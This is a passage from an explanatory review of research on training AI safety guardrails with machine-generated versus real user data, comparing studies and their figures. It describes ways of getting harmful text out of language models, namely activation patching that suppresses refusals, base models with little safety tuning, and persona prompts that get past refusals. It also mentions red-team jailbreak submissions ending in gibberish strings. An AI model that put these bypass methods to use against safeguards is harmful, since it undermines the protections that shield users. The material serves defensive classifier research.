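Supporters of generated data have a good answer to the invented example. The same model can rewrite the harmless texts too, so that all 2,000 texts are well punctuated. The punctuation rule then flags every text and is right only half the time, so the guardrail has to learn some other difference between the classes. Ant Group's matched pairs work this way, and Mistral goes further in its evaluation data for Shieldstral. In one example from *Shieldstral*, a language model turns a harmless question about controlling gravity with the mind into two unsafe texts, one describing physical violence and the other kidnapping. The guardrail has to classify each text by whether it describes deliberate physical harm. Both texts are alarming and come from the same model, so the guardrail has to rely on their content.

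Machine-like style can easily become a cue for harm again. Suppose the builder adds 2,000 harmless messages from chat logs to make the data more realistic. Half of the machine-written texts are harmful but none of the human-written ones are, so the style predicts harm. To avoid this, the builder needs to add harmful text from people or pass the new messages through the model too. A model may also write harmful and harmless text differently. For example, if it always states a harmful purpose openly, a guardrail could come to depend on that and miss users who only hint at it.

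Matching the classes also doesn't remove the divergence. It forces the guardrail to rely on content, but only on content as the generator expresses it. Mistral acknowledges in *Shieldstral* that the version trained with generated data "may suffer from distribution drift". Adding that data raised F1 from 61.1% to 84.4% on a validation set generated by the same language models. On validation data from *AEGIS2.0*, NVIDIA's dataset, F1 fell from 88.5% to 87.1%. A sceptic would expect a drop, but this one is small.

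### Cues that classifiers do not use

Even if a cue is present in the data, a classifier may not rely on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *UNMASK*. A language model proposed surface patterns that might give away the label, and software kept those that were associated with one label. They then edited texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. On a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, the word "never" was a strong sign of contradiction. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested, and its close relative RoBERTa relied on six. In sentiment classification of movie reviews, they found no pattern that the classifiers relied on. Guardrail builders could run a similar test by rewriting generated threats in a user's style and checking whether the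 scores fall.

*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) describes a similar result for a synthetic set of multiple-choice questions. Surface statistics such as variation in sentence length barely separated the right answers from the wrong ones. Training on a paraphrased version, meant to remove even those small differences, did not make the model rely on them any less. But this comparison is weak evidence because the trained models learned so little. They answered only 28% and 30% of the original questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

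O'Neill and colleagues came closest to running the experiment that would settle the dispute, which is to replace real training data with generated data. They trained small classifiers for individual policies on either real or generated data and tested them on seven public benchmarks. With the stronger of their two base models, average F1 was 82.0% for generated data and 84.2% for real data. The classifiers trained on generated data did better on four of the seven, including ToxicChat, where they scored 81.4% against 78.5%. With the weaker base model, they did slightly better on average.

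These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that generated harm is too different from real harm to be useful. They are weaker evidence against a milder version of that claim, because the team gave the generator examples of unsafe inputs to steer it towards each benchmark's subject matter, and a builder with only a written policy might not do as well.

Nearly all the shortfall with the stronger model came from OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where F1 was 70.2% with generated data and 86.7% with real data. Ilin and colleagues also did poorly on that benchmark, and they suspected their training data did not cover its wide range of harms. If they are right, a generated dataset that covered more kinds of harm could reduce the shortfall.

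## The case for combining generated and real data

O'Neill and colleagues compared guardrails trained on generated data with guardrails trained on real data, but a builder who has both can combine them. On this view, generated text can be used to train a guardrail before a product has users, and it covers harms too rare to appear in a sample of traffic. Real text then sets the boundary between harmful and harmless for the messages the product receives. Mistral's blending of two Shieldstral checkpoints is a step toward this approach.

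### How OpenAI built its moderation classifier

The idea of combining generated and real data is older than most current guardrails. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the classifier OpenAI built to moderate its own traffic. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

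They got around this "cold start" by having GPT-3 write the first examples. A template for self-harm specified the narrator, the narrator's age, when the act happened, the type of text (such as a forum post), a word to include and a phrase to avoid. It also asked for average writing with some errors. Software filled in these details at random to make the texts vary. The template ended with "The text starts below:", which suits a base model. People then labelled the results.

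Human labelling mattered. In a separate test, Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as they had labelled ones and took each label from the prompt. Adding this data made the classifier worse. They suspect that noisy labels do more harm when a builder has a large, clean dataset, whereas most studies that found a benefit had started with almost no labels.

Once they had a working classifier, they used it to choose which real messages people should label next, a technique called active learning. After masking personal information, they scored a large random sample of production traffic and picked messages in three ways:

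- at random, so that some of the data still reflected ordinary traffic,
- from messages that scored above a threshold, which were likely to be harmful, and
- from messages that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

To test this, they started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 production messages and labelled about 2,000. About 40% of the messages chosen by active learning were undesired, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%. At those rates, 2,000 labels yield about 37 examples of self-harm with active learning and about two with random selection.

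### Training a classifier to ignore the source

Public datasets differed from OpenAI's traffic in ways that had little to do with harm. Production messages were usually much longer, and the public texts often came from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia. In another case of shortcut learning, the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because so many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

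Markov and colleagues dealt with such cues partly by adding generated examples to correct them and partly through domain adversarial training. This adds a small network, the critic, which gives every text a score based on the classifier's internal representation of it. The critic learns to score labelled training text and production text as differently as possible. The classifier learns to represent texts so that the critic can't do this, while still predicting the labels. It minimises

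classification loss + 0.01 × |average critic score on training text − average critic score on production text|

The method needs production text but no labels, and the team used 100,000 unlabelled messages. It tries to reduce the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' limit, but it cannot resolve a disagreement about what counts as harmful.

The team then compared classifiers trained on three datasets, testing each on about 5,500 production messages. The first dataset had about 90,000 public examples. The second added 69,000 synthetic ones, and the third also added 60,000 labelled production messages. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of positive examples in the test set.

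| Category | Public | Public + synthetic | Public + synthetic, with critic | Public + synthetic + production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.777 | 0.911 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.507 | 0.443 |
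| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.356 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.621 |

The average score over the eight categories rises from 0.38 to 0.46 with synthetic data, to 0.53 when the critic is added, and to 0.71 with production labels and no critic. This is the best evidence for combining generated and real data, because the test messages came from real users of the product. Production labels helped in every category, and the classifier was close to useless for self-harm without either them or the critic.

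The experiment is less decisive about generated data. Markov and colleagues did not train a version on public and production data alone, so the table can't show whether the synthetic examples still helped once the team had real labels. Many of those examples came from templates the team wrote to correct false alarms about hate, such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was either a group of people or an object, so the synthetic data may have contained little about self-harm. A random sample of 5,500 messages would include only about five that involve self-harm, so the table's self-harm row is very noisy unless the team enriched the test set with such messages.

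### Libra-Guard: generated data first, "real-world" data second

Libra-Guard, a Chinese-language guardrail, is trained on generated and real data in separate stages. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Libra*, first had a Qwen chat model write harmful queries from combinations of harmful behaviours, task types, countries and specific events. They then generated responses with small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using both the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model to get enough unsafe responses. Using the base version is an easy way to obtain a model with minimal safety tuning, because developers of open models often publish both versions.

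Two larger models labelled every response, and the team kept only those on which both agreed. For each query, they kept one safe and one unsafe response, so a model could not predict the label from the query alone. This produced about 240,000 examples for the first stage, which they call pretraining.

The second stage used about 18,000 examples that Chen and colleagues call "real-world" data. The queries came from Safety-Prompts, a public dataset for testing the safety of Chinese language models, and the same models as before wrote the responses. This time, when the two labelling models disagreed on a response, the team kept it and had GPT-4o decide the label. "Real-world" therefore means that the queries came from an existing dataset, not from product logs. No person wrote the responses or chose the training labels.

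The team tested each stage on 5,720 examples that people had labelled. The table gives the accuracy of a model with 14 billion parameters.

| Training | "Real" queries | Generated queries | Translated from English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage only | 85.0% | 77.0% | 88.5% | 83.5% |
| First stage only | 85.1% | 78.9% | 89.9% | 84.6% |
| Both, mixed together | 85.5% | 79.1% | 90.2% | 84.9% |
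| First stage, then second | 85.3% | 83.0% | 91.1% | 86.5% |

Training in two stages scores better on average, but on the "real" queries the four versions differ by only half a point, or about six of 1,262 examples, which chance could easily explain. Nearly all of the gain was on generated and translated queries, which is odd if the second stage works by fitting the guardrail to real use.

A likelier explanation is that the second stage supplied harder examples with better labels. The team built that stage, like the "real" and generated parts of the test, from responses on which the same two labelling models disagreed, so its examples were about as difficult as the test's. When they used easy examples in that stage instead, average accuracy was 85.6%.

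The results give stronger support for training on generated data first. With the smallest amount of second-stage data, accuracy was about 82.5% with the first stage and 67.5% without it. The original chat model, with no guardrail training, scored 68.8%, so the small second-stage dataset did not improve accuracy on its own.

### How many real examples are enough

If real data is needed only to correct a guardrail already trained on generated data, a small amount might be enough. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) tested this idea on eight datasets, none of which concerns harmful content. Four involve checking claims against a text, and four involve answering questions about a text. Ashok and May kept the training set the same size while replacing more and more of the human-written examples with examples from GPT-3.5.

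Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with generated ones usually lowered performance only a little, but replacing the last 10% lowered it considerably. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human examples (2.5%) was reliably better than including none. The pattern was the same with other generators, including GPT-4. The decline also appeared when models were trained on some fact-checking datasets and tested on another, so the benefit of human examples was not just from learning the quirks of one dataset.

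They also estimated how much generated data a human example is worth. They fitted a curve to the scores of models trained only on generated data,

performance = a₀ + a₁ × log(number of generated examples),

then added 200 human examples and used the curve to find how much generated data would have had the same effect. On WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the answer was about 17,700 more examples on average, or 88 for each human one. On FEVER, which involves checking claims against Wikipedia, the median was 237, so a human example was worth little more than a generated one. The range is too wide to give a guardrail builder an exchange rate.

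Other studies give different thresholds. *The Synthetic Imputation Approach* (2025) tests generated texts in text classification where some categories have too few examples. The generated texts did as well as real ones if a category had at least 75 original texts. Overfitting increased below that number, though it was still modest at 50. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human and generated data at equal cost for teaching chatbots which answers people prefer. Generated data did better on small budgets. Human data caught up on helpfulness as budgets grew, but not on summarisation.

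The choice of test set can reverse the conclusion about how much generated data to use. *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification* (2025) reports that raising the generated share of the training data from zero to 90% increased F1 from 0.53 to 0.70 on a test set of real and generated articles, but sharply reduced performance on real-world fake news alone.

The closest study on guardrails varies the number of labelled prompts. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, gave a small classifier either 200 or 2,000 labelled prompts and treated the other 75,000 or so as unlabelled. Two uncensored models paraphrased the prompts, replacing harmful phrases with others that had the same intent. Whenever the classifier was confident about an unlabelled prompt, it was trained to give the paraphrase the same verdict.

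With 2,000 labels, the best version had an F1 of 0.856 on WildGuardTest, against 0.870 for a classifier trained on all 77,000 labels. Ordinary training on the same 2,000 labels gave 0.828, so the paraphrases contributed only part of the best version's score. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the paraphrases lowered F1 from 0.659 to 0.585. Dinută and colleagues suggest that their unlabelled text was not diverse enough. It all came from WildGuard's training data, and they note that GPT models generated 85% of that data. Their result shows that a builder can use fewer labels, but not that a builder needs little real text.

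Choosing the right examples can further reduce the number needed. Google Research (2025) reported cutting training data by up to 10,000 times in work on unsafe ads. According to a summary of the method, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), a language model labels a large pool of examples, software finds similar examples with opposite labels, and experts judge only those. The team then retrains the model and repeats the process.

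None of these studies varied the share of organic text in a guardrail's training data, so figures such as 75 or 125 examples are only rough guides, and a guardrail may need more. Ashok and May cite earlier work that found synthetic data less useful for subjective tasks, and people often disagree about what is harmful.

### Attacks submitted by researchers

*SusFactor*, by Silverstein, Golub and colleagues, directly tests the effect of adding a small amount of human-sourced data to a guardrail's training set. The guardrail is a classifier trained to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. It was developed at 0DIN, which pays security researchers to submit attacks that work on commercial chatbots. These red-team attacks made up 3,426 of the 68,935 training examples, and most of the rest came from public datasets.

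The team trained one version with the submitted attacks and one without, and tested both on 338 successful attacks and 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

| Measure | With submitted attacks | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 12.1% | 77.5% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Chance of scoring a random attack above a random harmless prompt | 95.4% | 73.3% |

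The first row exaggerates the difference, because both versions used a threshold of 0.5, at which the version without the attacks flagged almost nothing. It would have caught more at a lower threshold. The last row does not depend on the threshold and still shows a large gap. On WildGuardTest, the same measure fell from 87.8% to 80.0%. Silverstein and colleagues stress that the submissions were only 5% of the training data, but they were 18% of the malicious examples. The team trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

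They conclude that the submitted attacks supply something synthetic data does not. The results for each type of attack suggest, more narrowly, that the submissions mostly added a missing format, attacks that end in a string of gibberish. An algorithm finds these strings by searching for text that makes a chatbot comply. Without the submissions, the classifier missed between 85% and 96% of these attacks. For attacks in fluent English, the share missed rose much less, from 11.6% to 31.9%. A builder who knew about the gibberish format could have produced examples by running the algorithm, so the researchers' contribution was the knowledge that such attacks belonged in the training data. Few ordinary users type such strings, so the experiment provides little evidence about everyday abuse or self-harm.

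### Logs are private, slow to gather and incomplete

One objection to combining generated and real data is that real data is often unavailable when a builder needs it. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, make this point from experience at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. A chatbot needs a guardrail on the day it launches, before it has any user messages, so they trained one entirely on generated prompts. Some data is hard to collect at any stage. Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, point out that building datasets of cyberbullying among children strains resources and raises ethical problems.

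The timing is a problem only if real data is used alone. Chua and colleagues propose active learning "once real user data arrives", because actual use might differ from what their generator wrote. Privacy is a harder problem. Masking names and addresses helps, but a message about self-harm can identify its writer without either. Active learning reduces the number of messages annotators read, and domain adversarial training uses messages that no annotator has to read. Still, some companies aren't allowed to process their users' messages for this purpose.

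Logs can also miss harms, partly because existing guardrails filter them out. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, describe a Google system that detects ads that are offensive when paired with a user's search, such as an ad for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old. They included rejected ads in their sample because the ads that users saw would have lacked everything that existing filters were already catching.

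Kumar and colleagues searched real data for rare offensive ads instead of generating examples. They linked ads with similar images and landing pages, spread the "offensive" label from known cases to their neighbours, and used the results to find borderline cases. People labelled several thousand of these, and a large model trained on those labels labelled millions more to train a smaller, faster one. In a live test, the small model cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with the previous system, at the same false positive rate, though another Google model judged the pairs rather than people. The result suggests that a company with enough traffic can find rare harms without a generator, but this system handles about 100 billion pairs a day.

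With less traffic, active learning can easily miss a harm that the current classifier does not recognise. Messages containing it score near zero, so only the random part of the sample can include them. If one message in 6,000 contains the harm, a random sample of 2,000 will probably include none. Generated data can help if somebody has thought of the harm. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write hate speech about 34 identity groups, because existing datasets cover some groups poorly. They report that the generated text substantially improved detectors' performance on other datasets.

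A generator doesn't help with a harm that nobody has thought to request. Builders have to get a first example from users' complaints, outside researchers or chance in the random sample before they can generate more.

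## Does a model that does not refuse write the way harmful users write?

Once a builder knows which harm to ask for, the generator has to comply and write something close to what a person would write. Removing a model's refusals helps it comply but may not make its writing any more like a person's.

Suppose a builder asks for a message in which someone threatens a neighbour over a barking dog. The table shows four invented replies.

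| Reply | Harmful? | Like a user's message? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with threats." | No | No |
| "Your dog is upsetting me and I'd like us to find a solution." | No | Yes |
| "Should your dog disturb me again, I shall ensure that you suffer for it." | Yes | No |
| "that dog barks 1 more time n im coming round there" | Yes | Yes |

A keyword filter would remove a refusal, and a label check should remove a polite complaint written in place of a threat. A stiffly worded threat would pass both checks and enter the training data with a correct label, even though few people would word a threat that way. A builder therefore can't tell from a low refusal rate whether the model's threats read like ones an angry neighbour would write.

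### Which models comply

*ToxiLab* (2024) provides some of the most detailed figures on compliance, though the models it tested are now several generations old. It prompted six families of open models for hate speech and for content targeting political figures, then counted the share of outputs that were valid examples.

| Model | Political content | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | at least 85% | at least 85% |
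| Vicuna 13B | at least 70% | at least 85% |
| Llama 2 13B | at least 85% | at most 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | at least 65% | at most 10% |
| Falcon 7B | at least 60% | at most 30% |
| Bloom 7B | at least 60% | at most 10% |
| Gemma 7B | at least 50% | refused |

Compliance depended on the request as well as the model. A builder who tested Llama 2 13B on political content would think it complies readily, but would then get almost no usable hate speech from it.

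Safety training is a doubtful explanation for Bloom's refusals, though the team attributes both Bloom's and Gemma's refusals to it. Bloom's standard release is a base model and may have failed to follow the instructions. The contrast between Llama and Vicuna is more informative, because Vicuna is a version of Llama that researchers fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. The large difference in hate speech probably comes from this tuning rather than from what the underlying model can write.

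Human annotators approved the quality of Mistral's and Vicuna's output for both kinds of content, but the team found it less varied than GPT-4's and often repetitive or formulaic. Prompted models in general tended to write blunt hate and seldom anything subtle.

The team then fine-tuned Mistral on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless human-labelled texts. To see whether this improved the data Mistral generated, they trained a small classifier on that data. The table gives the classifier's F1 on human-labelled text.

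| Content | Mistral, prompted only | Fine-tuned on this category | Fine-tuned on hate, violence and sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.608 | 0.590 | 0.672 |
| Sexual content | 0.534 | 0.755 | 0.835 |
| Violence | 0.700 | not reported | 0.713 |
| Self-harm | 0.560 | not reported | 0.541 |

Fine-tuning the generator made a large difference for sexual content and very little for violence. For hate speech, it helped only when the fine-tuning data covered several harms. That mixture did not include self-harm, and F1 for self-harm fell slightly. It rose to 0.788 when the team added harmful examples from a GPT model to the mixture.

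The classifier's F1 score cannot establish the team's conclusion that fine-tuning made the generated text more varied and realistic. The classifier may have improved because Mistral complied more often or stayed closer to the subject. The test texts also came from the same datasets as the fine-tuning texts, so Mistral may have learned features specific to those datasets. Fine-tuning also did not remove all politeness from the output. One generated text read, "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite."

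### Compliance with diluted text

That reply is easy to spot, but a model can also tone down a text without saying so. Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) suspect in *ToxiGAN* that this happens often. They used four hate-speech datasets from Twitter, Gab, Reddit and Discord. They kept half of the labelled training data, replaced the rest with text from various generators, and trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on the result. The table gives F1 for the toxic classes, in per cent, averaged over the four datasets.

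| Source of the other half | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.3 | 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B, no examples in the prompt | 44.4 | 46.6 |
| Mistral 7B, five real examples in the prompt | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| The original texts | 46.4 | 48.8 |

Adding text from GPT-4.1 nano lowered performance, cutting BERT's F1 from 34.6% to 26.0% on the dataset from Twitter and Gab. Li and colleagues suggest that safety training leads such models to write text that is "grammatically fluent but often semantically neutral or diluted". They add that even Mistral, which has looser restrictions, may tend to write politely because of its instruction tuning. If so, a model that complies with every request can still be a poor source of harmful text.

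The team did not test this explanation. They ran a toxicity scorer on their own generator's output but report no such scores for the language models. The models also differed in size, and the team prompted them differently, so the table can't isolate the effect of safety training.

The two Mistral rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same generator. Showing Mistral five real examples raised average F1 by about one point, with nearly all of the gain on two of the four datasets. Without examples, Mistral's text performed about as well as duplicate copies of the real toxic texts, which gave 44.6% and 46.6%.

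ToxiGAN, the team's own method, uses a language model to write only neutral sentences, while small networks with no safety tuning learn to write toxic ones from users' real posts. Training alternates between pushing the small networks' output away from the neutral sentences in meaning and pushing it toward text that another network accepts as real. On average, the small networks' text was more useful than that of much larger models, but the margin over the best language model was only about one point with BERT and half a point with RoBERTa.

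### Models with their refusals removed

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, studied language models that no longer refuse. They worked on detoxification, which means rewriting a rude sentence politely without changing its meaning. Models learn to do this from pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. In ParaDetox, the standard dataset, people wrote neutral versions of real toxic comments. Pletenev and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could write the toxic sentences for such pairs.

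The experiment used two Llama 3 models, two Qwen3 models and Cogito v1, all "activation-patched". Activation patching suppresses the pattern that leads to a refusal by altering a model's internal activations while it runs. Each model was shown a few examples and told to make a text toxic, with profanity if possible, while keeping the meaning. Each rewrote the neutral half of ParaDetox and a set of negative film reviews, which produced ten datasets.

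The team then trained a separate copy of BART, an older language model suited to rewriting, on each dataset and on the human data, and tested every copy on ParaDetox's test set. The joint score combines the other three measures and is close to their product.

| Training data | Toxicity removed | Meaning kept | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.865 | 0.481 |
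| Generated from ParaDetox's neutral sentences | 0.794–0.868 | 0.619–0.645 | 0.844–0.862 | 0.428–0.459 |
| Generated from film reviews | 0.812–0.875 | 0.472–0.559 | 0.764–0.801 | 0.322–0.362 |

Human data gave the best joint score. All ten generated datasets scored lower, with losses ranging from 5% for the best ParaDetox rewrites to 33% for the worst film reviews.

The separate measures suggest that the two groups failed for different reasons. Detoxifiers trained on film reviews removed toxicity about as often as those trained on ParaDetox rewrites (0.849 against 0.840 on average). They did much worse on meaning and fluency, probably because film reviews are unlike the comments in the test set and were already negative before the rewriting. Detoxifiers trained on ParaDetox rewrites kept the meaning about as well as those trained on human data, but were worse at removing toxicity. The ParaDetox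 results are the better guide to whether machine-written insults differ from real ones, and they show a moderate drop in performance.

Part of that loss may come from the test, since the human training data and the test set belong to the same dataset. But Pletenev and colleagues also describe an earlier study of theirs, in which models trained on real toxic sentences paired with machine-written neutral versions did about as well as models trained on fully human data. So the problem seems to come from the machine-written toxic sentences.

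### Is a small vocabulary to blame?

Pletenev and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the generated insults. The human data contained 390 distinct insults, while the generated datasets contained between 293 and 386. After detoxification, the model trained on human data left 34 distinct insults in the test sentences, and the others left between 36 and 49. They call this a clear correlation between variety and performance.

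Without the human data, the team's own figures do not support the idea that a larger vocabulary prevents failures. If it did, generated datasets with more distinct insults should have left fewer failures, and the correlation would be strongly negative. It is about +0.12 across the ten generated datasets and −0.12 with the human dataset added, both close to zero. Among the five film-review datasets alone it is −0.59, the direction the team would expect, but five points are too few to rely on.

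The joint scores don't fit the explanation any better. Every film-review dataset had more distinct insults than the ParaDetox rewrites by Llama 3 72B, Qwen3 8B or Cogito, but a much lower joint score.

The team also points out that models repeat the same insults. Qwen3 32B used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. Qwen's most common word made up 56% of the uses of its five most frequent terms, compared with 42% in the human data and 41% for Llama 3 8B. By this measure, Llama's swearing was no more repetitive than people's, but detoxifiers trained on its text still did worse than those trained on Qwen's.

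Variety may still matter. A count of distinct insults is a crude measure because a word that appears once counts as much as one that appears thousands of times. The team could test their explanation by replacing the insults in the generated sentences to match how often people use each one, then retraining. If the gap remained, something else would have to explain it, such as where the insults appear or how the rest of the sentence reads. In the paper's three examples, the human sentences are in lower case with no final punctuation, while the models' versions all start with a capital letter.

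Detoxification is also a different task from classification. A detoxifier has to find every insult in a sentence, but a classifier can flag the sentence after recognising one. A classifier also doesn't have to preserve meaning, which is where the film-review versions lost most. For a guardrail, the loss from machine-written insults could therefore be smaller than these joint scores suggest. It could also be larger for harms without rude words, such as a calm threat or a veiled request for self-harm methods, which this experiment did not cover.

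### Rewritten 4chan posts

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots will carry out ordinary tasks, such as translation, on harmful material. Their main experiment used generated material, so they checked whether real material would have given different results. They found little difference between real and rewritten text.

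Researchers took 200 posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, that OpenAI's Moderation API had labelled harmful. The API is a classifier service that grew out of work by Markov and colleagues. Uncensored models rewrote the posts, and the API still labelled 184 of the rewrites (92%) harmful. The researchers then gave nine chatbots these 184 rewrites and their originals, each with nine tasks, and counted how many tasks led to a harmful response.

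Chatbots gave harmful responses about as often to the rewrites as to the real posts. On average, GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses on 3.27 of the nine tasks with real posts and 3.20 with rewrites. The largest difference for any chatbot was 0.10. An uncensored model can therefore rewrite a real post for this purpose without losing what made it harmful.

The check is weaker evidence about guardrails. The same API chose the original posts, screened the rewrites and judged the chatbots' responses, so the experiment left out any harm that the API does not recognise. Whether a chatbot agrees to translate a text presumably depends on what the text is about, which the rewriting was meant to preserve. A classifier can also learn from wording and punctuation during training, but Chu and colleagues did not train one. They also started from real posts, so their rewrites kept subjects and targets that a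 model working from scratch would have to invent.

### Giving the generator a character to play

Another way to make generated text more like users' text is to tell the model who it is writing as. Lee, Shin and colleagues did this with ordinary safety-tuned models in *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026). They gave each model a real Reddit thread, an invented user profile and a strategy for causing trouble, such as shocking people. The profile included an age, interests, favourite forums and a typical comment length. Each model wrote 3,000 comments.

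The profiles and strategies increased compliance. For trolling (comments meant to provoke), two language models judged 82.8% of GPT-4o's comments harmful without them and 97.2% with them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share was above 99% either way. Five people also distinguished 50 trolling comments from 50 deliberately helpful ones with 88.8% accuracy, although the two kinds are easy to tell apart.

When GPT-4o was given openly abusive categories but no profile, its output contained only 152 distinct words. The reported ratio of distinct words to all words implies that the output totaled only about 400 words, compared with about 38,000 when the model had a character to play. The small vocabulary is almost certainly due to refusals. Prompting the model to play a character got past most of them without removing its safety tuning.

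It is harder to say whether the generated comments resembled real ones. Lee and colleagues used embeddings to measure how much the comments differed from one another in meaning. The average distance was 0.920, compared with 0.599 to 0.932 for eight existing datasets of human-written or human-edited text. The generated comments were thus about as varied as the most varied of these datasets, but two datasets can be equally varied and still differ in content and style.

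Existing detectors caught a smaller share of the generated comments than of human ones. Four detectors caught an average of 13.5% of the generated trolling, compared with 24.2% and 28.7% for two datasets of real trolling. For abusive comments, they caught 31.1% of the generated ones and 63.2% of the real ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that their comments are harder to detect and therefore make a better test. The lower rates could also be due to the comments being milder than real abuse, and the team acknowledges that safety tuning may reduce overt aggression in a model's output.

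Their examples also show a difference in style. One human troll dismisses a video game in nine words, the last four in capitals. A generated troll, playing a 34-year-old toy collector, writes two complete, well-punctuated sentences comparing Korean pop stars' usernames to plastic surgery.

### Self-harm queries from people and from models

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written and generated queries about self-harm. The team, mostly at Google, collected three sets. The first was an existing human-written dataset. For the second, the team gave a language model a definition of self-harm and told it to write a query in a user's tone. The third came from the NodeSyn method, which divides a subject into three levels of topics, searches for published research on each, and writes queries for the groups of people concerned. The table gives the share of queries that three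 unnamed guardrails judged safe.

| Guardrail | Human-written | Generic prompt | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 36% | 73% |
| B | 14% | 11% | 56% |
| C | 40% | 2% | 47% |

If generated queries were a good substitute for human ones, each guardrail would miss about the same share of both. Guardrails A and B missed similar shares of the generic and human queries. Guardrail C missed 40% of the human queries but almost none of the generic ones, so its result on the generic queries is badly misleading. The miss rate on NodeSyn's queries was close to the human figure for C but far from it for A and B.

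Rashid and colleagues see NodeSyn's high figures as evidence that guardrails overlook subtle, indirect requests. This is plausible, since they found the generic queries less subtle than the other two sets, but some of the NodeSyn queries may be safe. The method generates queries for groups such as researchers and healthcare professionals, and every query in the category "previous self-harm episodes" involved healthcare professionals. A guardrail that allows a nurse's question about a patient's history has not necessarily made a mistake. The team's reviewers checked whether the queries were about self-harm, not whether a guardrail should flag them.

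The human set also has a problem. It comes from a paper on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media forums, so it may consist of posts to other people rather than questions to a chatbot. People describing despair on a forum would write differently from people asking an AI system for help, and a chatbot guardrail needs to recognise both.

The instructions can also give generated text an obvious marker. For a parallel set of medical advice queries, the generic prompt told the model to include an attempt to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Guardrail A classified only 2% of those queries as safe, compared with 67% of human-written medical queries. The low rate may be due to these attempts, which most people seeking medical advice would not think to include.

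### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies isolates the effect of safety tuning on generated training data. That would require comparing data from two versions of the same generator that differ only in safety tuning. No published study seems to have made this comparison for guardrails.

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, come closest. They used a single generator, OLMo 2 7B, and got undesirable text from it in two ways. One was a prompt written to provoke it. The other was activation steering, which changes the model's internal state as it writes:

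new state = old state + strength × direction

In the simplest version, the direction is the average difference between the model's internal states on 128 bad texts and on 128 acceptable ones. Adding the toxicity direction should push each generated word toward toxic language. The team replaced only the bad examples in existing training sets with generated ones, then trained a classifier on each modified set. The table gives the chance that the classifier scores a random bad text above a random acceptable one, with both drawn from the original test data.

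| Problem to detect | Original examples | Prompted | Best steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 92.6% | 83.6% | 81.4% |
| Flattery of the user | 94.4% | 73.9% | 78.1% |
| Claims that a source text doesn't support | 76.8% | 62.0% | 69.7% |
| Invented facts | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.1% |

For toxicity, the problem closest to a guardrail's usual work, replacing the original examples lowered the score by at least nine points, and steering never outperformed prompting. The last column also overstates how well steering works, because it shows the best of 28 attempts for each problem. Steering outperformed prompting in only 29 of the 112 total attempts.

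Stronger steering generally made the bad behaviour more pronounced, but it also made the texts more alike. For flattery and unsupported claims, the datasets that showed the behaviour most clearly tended to produce worse classifiers (correlations of −0.41 and −0.57). A generator chosen for how readily it writes something extreme may therefore produce worse training data.

The losses may partly be due to shortcut learning. All the bad examples came from OLMo and all the acceptable ones from the original data, so a classifier could learn to recognise OLMo's writing. Steering also differs from removing safety tuning because it pushes the model toward toxicity, whereas an uncensored model no longer tends to refuse but may otherwise write exactly as before.

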